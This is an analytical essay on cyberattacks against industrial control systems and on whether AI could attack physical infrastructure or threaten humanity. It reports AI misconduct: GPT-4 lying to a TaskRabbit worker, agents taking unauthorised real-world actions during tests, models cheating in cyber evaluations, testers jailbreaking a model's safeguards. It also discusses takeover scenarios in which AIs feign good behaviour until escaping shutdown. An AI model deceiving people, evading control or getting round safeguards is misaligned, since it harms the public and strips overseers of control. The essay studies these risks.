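Triton came closer than any other attack to threatening lives directly. In 2017 it hit the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers work separately from the ordinary control system and shut the plant down if, for example, pressure rises too far. If they are disabled, a leak or runaway reaction that would normally cause a shutdown could kill workers.

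The attackers gained remote access to the safety controllers and loaded malware that could rewrite their memory. A physical key on the controller can block such changes, but staff had left it in the position that allows programming. The malware caused a fault in June 2017 and again in August, and both times the controllers shut the plant down as designed and nobody was hurt. Staff did not recognise the first shutdown as an attack, and investigators found the malware only after the second.

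In an indictment unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The prosecutors allege that the malware was meant to make the safety system work unsafely while appearing normal, which would have let the attackers cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas. That capability is well established, but it is less clear whether anyone planned to use it, since the attackers triggered the shutdowns by accident and lost their access before going further.

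### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers entered through internet-facing firewalls that did not require a second login step. They then used default passwords to reach the controllers that report to the grid operator. On some controllers they installed firmware with 240 bytes overwritten at the point where the program starts, which made the devices restart endlessly. On others they deleted the files. The grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska calculated that Poland's grid would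 have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped generating.

The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been inside its network, on and off, since March. Security software blocked their attempt to erase its computers, so the heating continued. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The technical findings do not show how erasing data at the plant would have caused a blackout, though losing its heat in such weather would still have been serious.

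The attackers did stop machinery at the smaller plant, which heats about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route. They went from a wind farm's firewall to a cellular router, which connected to a private mobile network that the grid operator used. They found a controller at the heat plant on the same network, and it still had its default password. The wind farm and the plant had no other connection.

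After a week of exploring the plant's systems, the attackers switched its controllers to "stop" and locked them with new passwords. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading backups. The outage was short, and customers kept heat and electricity. The turbine survived, but the attackers had damaged the controller they had entered through so badly that it would no longer start.

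The plant's staff at first blamed maintenance contractors. Investigators recognised the attack only because they knew what had happened elsewhere that day.

Russia is the likely culprit, though investigators disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks largely matched those of a group linked to the FSB, the domestic security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed with moderate confidence to a different group, Sandworm (The Hacker News, 2026). The British government and the European Union blamed the FSB's Center 16 in July 2026, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska's later analysis does not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone.

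### Water systems and a British generator, 2026

In late July 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities across the United States. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) cites reports from at least seven states. The attackers found controllers connected directly to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, which locked operators out. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

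A pump stopped in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. Workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* adds that residents never lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. A county near Atlanta briefly told people to boil their water after a pumping station failed. Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

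Iran was the main suspect, but by 12 August the US government had not officially named anyone. US agencies had earlier warned of a more dangerous kind of attack than a lockout. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agencies had seen Iranian hackers alter controllers' programs so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting its operators.

Much less is known about a British case from the same month. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) repeats a newspaper report that hackers shut down a plant for four days. The government confirmed only that an incident affected a "small-scale energy generator" and never put the wider system at risk. SecurityWeek notes that most of the coverage relies on that one newspaper's account, so the duration and the link to Iran are weakly supported.

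Smaller attacks in northern Europe had similar results. An Associated Press article in Newsday lists a 2024 attack on a Danish water utility that left some houses without water and an April 2025 attack that changed the flow of water from a Norwegian dam. Officials in both countries blamed hackers linked to Russia.

### Disputed cases

Several incidents cited in this debate are weaker evidence than they sound. The oldest is the CIA's supposed sabotage of a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Thomas Reed, the former US official who is the source of the story, put the blast at three kilotons in a 2004 memoir. A former KGB officer from the region replied that the only explosion he remembered from that year was caused by poor construction, and that workers repaired the pipe within a day. In an account published in 1996, Gus Weiss, the White House adviser who proposed the sabotage programme, mentioned flawed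 turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. Nobody has produced independent evidence for Reed's version.

The Irish Times also mentions accusations that Iran caused a huge power cut in Turkey in 2015. European grid operators investigated the blackout and traced it to an ordinary grid failure. Several major lines were out of service when another overloaded and tripped, and the failure spread.

In February 2021 the sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to poison the water of Oldsmar, Florida. An operator had seen the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used to treat the water, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and had immediately changed it back. Two years later the former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Even if the operator had not reversed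 the change, the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes, and other sensors should have raised an alarm first.

In September 2020, ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) disabled systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city instead, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. News reports called it the first death from a cyberattack. Prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but concluded that she was already so ill that the delay had made no difference.

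### The record of deaths, and what famous cases leave out

Deliberate attacks have mostly caused outages and ruined computers. Confirmed damage to heavy machinery is rare. Besides Stuxnet, the best-known example is an attack on a German steelworks. Germany's cybersecurity office reported in 2014 that intruders had caused failures that left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace properly, and that the damage was massive. The office did not name the plant, so outsiders cannot check the details.

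None of the attacks on industrial equipment described here is known to have killed anyone directly. The best evidence of deaths from hacking is indirect and comes from hospitals. In June 2024 ransomware disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. One hospital trust later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly and that a long wait for a test result, caused by the attack, was one of several contributing factors. *Hacked to Death?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated from US insurance records that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed 42 to 67 elderly or disabled patients between 2016 and 2021. This statistical estimate cannot identify individual victims.

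Large power cuts can also kill people. In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, and for more than an hour operators did not realise that their lines were failing. The resulting blackout reached about 50 million people. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out* (2012), estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 was far smaller. It cut off about 225,000 customers, and staff restored power within hours.

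Recovery by hand is one reason the attacks did so little lasting harm, and the attackers' choices are probably another. A government that wants to frighten an enemy's population may not want to kill civilians and risk retaliation. When Russia has wanted Ukrainians to go without power for long periods, it has used missiles. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that pro-Russian hackers defaced the electricity company's website in December 2026, while Kyiv residents endured outages caused by Russian strikes. The lack of deaths is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled attacker who wanted to kill could do.

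The famous cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed. People remember Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts because those attacks worked, and failed attempts rarely become public. The United States alone has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and the attackers of July 2026 targeted controllers that their owners had left exposed.

Some successful attacks are also missing from the public record. Staff at the Polish heat plant blamed a contractor, and staff at the Saudi plant did not recognize the first Triton shutdown as an attack. Oldsmar, by contrast, was listed as an attack for two years before officials cast doubt on it.

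Even a random sample of 30 attacks on industrial equipment in which nobody died would be compatible with a risk of nearly one in ten that an attack kills someone. If each attack had a probability p of killing, the chance of seeing no deaths in the sample would be (1 − p)³⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.095.

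## What AI systems can do to physical equipment, and whether that could threaten humanity

People chose Stuxnet's target, studied the plant and tested the code on real centrifuges, so Stuxnet does not show that an AI could do the same by itself. Most evidence on that question comes from tests in which researchers let an AI system attack a practice network.

### Tests on industrial control systems

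The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on "cyber ranges", networks of computers that it sets up for practice attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the attack on it as having seven steps. Another, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network and a goal, such as disrupting equipment, and must find a series of weaknesses and link them without human help.

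In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had become the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Early versions of the next model, Mythos 5, did worse in AISI's tests, reaching only two of the range's seven industrial milestones. AISI drew no strong conclusion from this, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.

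Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 30% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Cooling Tower recorded suspicious activity but had no defenders to respond to it. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to check how a model reached its goal before counting a success.

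In October 2026, the American contractor Booz Allen tested AI models on real machinery, giving them eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory of industrial equipment. The models met every objective. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control system in just over 16 minutes. (OT, or operational technology, is the industry's term for such systems.) They adapted when something blocked them, and they moved physical equipment within minutes. But moving a machine is easier than breaking it. Stuxnet's makers had to work out which pressures and speeds would wreck a rotor, and then how to get past a system that protected it.

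The newest result concerns office computers, although the test is called Zero Energy. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the public versions would not behave the same way. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The result still matters for industrial plants, because attackers usually have to cross an office network to reach the controllers, and Mythos Preview got stuck at that stage in April.

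OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and used them to break into it. Experts were not allowed to help. The model took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 to break into the official release. None of the cyber tests OpenAI lists for the model was run on an industrial control system.

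The security company Irregular also tested the model on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. Many utilities, however, are not fully hardened. The attackers in Poland got in through default passwords, and those who attacked American waterworks in 2026 found controllers that their owners had connected directly to the internet.

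In all these tests, people chose the target and set the goal, and the models did the work needed to reach it. Similar work took the hackers in Ukraine months in 2015. The tests are strong evidence that an AI can carry out an attack on poorly defended industrial equipment once a person has given it a target and a goal. They are weaker evidence that it could cause serious damage, because no published test has required a model to wreck heavy machinery or to keep a plant shut down while its staff tried to restart it by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did.

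### A break-in at a Mexican water utility

The best-documented real attack of this kind took place in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including the utility that runs water and drainage for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the intrusion at the utility from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI wrote.

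The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Nothing suggests that the attacker had set out to reach industrial equipment. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial side, identified its function, and singled it out as a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial control system, so the attack had no physical effect.

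Dragos concludes that AI made the attacker faster but contributed no new industrial techniques, and reports that it has not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in any real attack. But Claude also supplied knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked, which bears on the dispute between Langner and Slayton about how much an attacker must know about a plant. An AI can evidently provide what is in manuals, but the Monterrey attack did not get far enough to test whether it can provide what engineers never write down. The attack also came before Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so it is a poor guide to what later models could do.

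AI agents also acted outside their developers' control in 2026, as in the Hugging Face break-in. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reports that in July, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The published accounts of the two incidents describe no physical harm.

### Acting through the internet

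An AI that could black out a city would still be far from able to kill everyone. People who think an AI could kill everyone argue that it would not need a body, because it could use people to carry out physical tasks.

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AIs.

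Karnofsky assumes that each AI can do whatever a person can do when working remotely, but not that it is cleverer than people. The AIs would be powerful because there would be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. They could also recruit human allies with pay, lies or blackmail, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and develop weapons.

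Some evidence supports the part of Karnofsky's scenario about recruiting people. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. But that was one small favour, and Karnofsky's scenario requires many people to do much more suspicious things over a long period.

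His comparison is also weak in one respect, because humans can unplug the servers that AIs run on, whereas nobody on Earth could switch off people on another planet. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but answers that they could behave well until they had secured servers elsewhere, perhaps on property that human allies rented for them. He assumes throughout that the AIs cooperate with one another and want to defeat humanity, and leaves the reasons for other essays.

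Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say on the website If Anyone Builds It that being on a computer with an internet connection "isn't much of a limitation". They argue that pulling the plug would not work because a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. They also argue that slow physical experiments would delay a more intelligent system less, because it would learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. Stuxnet suggests that this has limits, since its makers needed a working cascade filled with uranium gas to test their code. A cleverer attacker might have needed fewer tests, but would probably still have needed the cascade or the help of somebody who had one.

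### Whether intelligence brings power

In the 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski disputed the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent being gets its way. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could not have made the cat go in, however well he understood it. Because Hawking was almost completely paralysed, Ceglowski added that a muscular Einstein would have had trouble too. He also cited the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s, which the soldiers lost despite having machine guns.

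The examples leave out money and language. Nobody can bribe a cat or lie to it, but people work for strangers and believe false stories every day. Paying hunters also worked better against the emus than sending soldiers. After the soldiers gave up, the authorities offered bounties, and hunters claimed about 57,000 in six months of 1934. Ceglowski is still right that intelligence doesn't guarantee success. A plan to defeat humanity would have many steps, and at each one people might refuse, notice or behave unpredictably.

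### Dependence on human workers

An AI also needs people to operate power stations, repair cables and run chip factories. If it killed them all today, it would soon lose electricity and could not replace chips as they failed. This extends Archer's point about the mines and refineries that robots require.

The usual answer is that this dependence will shrink. Companies have commercial reasons to automate the work, and Karnofsky expects humans to build AI into the whole economy for the same reasons, possibly including large numbers of robots and weapons. A hostile AI could wait for that to happen. How long it would have to wait depends on progress in robotics, which the tests of hacking skill don't measure.

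An AI might also keep the workers alive and make them work, by paying or threatening them. That would not be extinction, but it would still be an existential risk if people could never regain control. Karnofsky counts a world in which humans are "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained" as a defeat. The need for workers is therefore a good reason to doubt sudden extinction in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of control. The argument also holds only if the AI aims to keep running. An AI that pursued a destructive goal without regard for its own survival would have no reason to spare the people who maintained it.

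### RAND's attempt to construct an extinction scenario

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical that AI could do this. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

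The team examined three threats, including nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the team thinks some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

Disease was more plausible, although it would have to kill almost everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of about 8.1 billion people would leave some 810,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but that an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

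Ordinary climate change would not wipe out humanity either, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get that much manufactured without international monitors stopping it.

The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

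- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching nuclear weapons;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on without humans, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed.

According to the team, an AI that lacked any of these would fail. The last requirement partly fills the gap in the argument from human labour, because even an AI that did not care about its own survival would have to keep running long enough to finish. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it. Someone might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

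The study makes the physical-reach objection more precise. Stuxnet is mainly relevant to the requirement for physical control, but even there only slightly, because controlling one plant's centrifuges is far from controlling a global chemical industry. It is also a small example of people unknowingly helping an attack, since contractors probably carried the code into the plant. It is not relevant to the other two requirements.

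The study's main limitation is that it covers only known threats. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to invent technologies that nobody has thought of. An analysis of known weapons cannot rule that out, but it gives no reason to expect it either.

### Guarding machines or restricting AI

If an AI can do harm only through machines and people, one possible policy is to guard the dangerous machines and leave intelligence alone, as a commenter under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* proposed. Vermeer's recommendations are similar. He rejects shutting AI down because people greatly value its benefits. Instead, he would reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve the monitoring of pandemics. He also supports research on AI safety. His physical measures also work against human attackers, and they don't depend on settling whether AI will ever be hostile.

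Industrial plants can protect their machines with better passwords, separate networks and hardware protection that software cannot override. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that developers of industrial control systems may lack both money and access to the best AI models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted defenders access to such models, and the paper recommends extending the programme to the systems that run critical infrastructure.

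Physical equipment is hard to defend because defenders have to protect every waterworks and power plant, while an attacker can pick the weakest. Owners also keep connecting equipment to software because it saves money. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about AI itself, answering "They won't" to the question of whether developers can just keep an AI in a box. Finally, an AI could also act through people, who can't be secured the way equipment can.

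Restricting AI is also difficult in practice, because testers have partly defeated the safeguards. Anthropic blocks the public version of its strongest model from helping with dangerous cyber work, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives attacks on critical public infrastructure as an example of what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Within hours of getting access to the previous version, Fable 5, AISI's staff found a way to make it answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one.

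Such safeguards also do nothing about models that anyone can download and modify. In 2026, AISI found that the best of these models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a company's safeguards will delay the spread of a dangerous capability by less than a year. Industrial controllers often stay in service for more than a decade, so when the capability spreads, most of the controllers in use will be ones that are already installed today.
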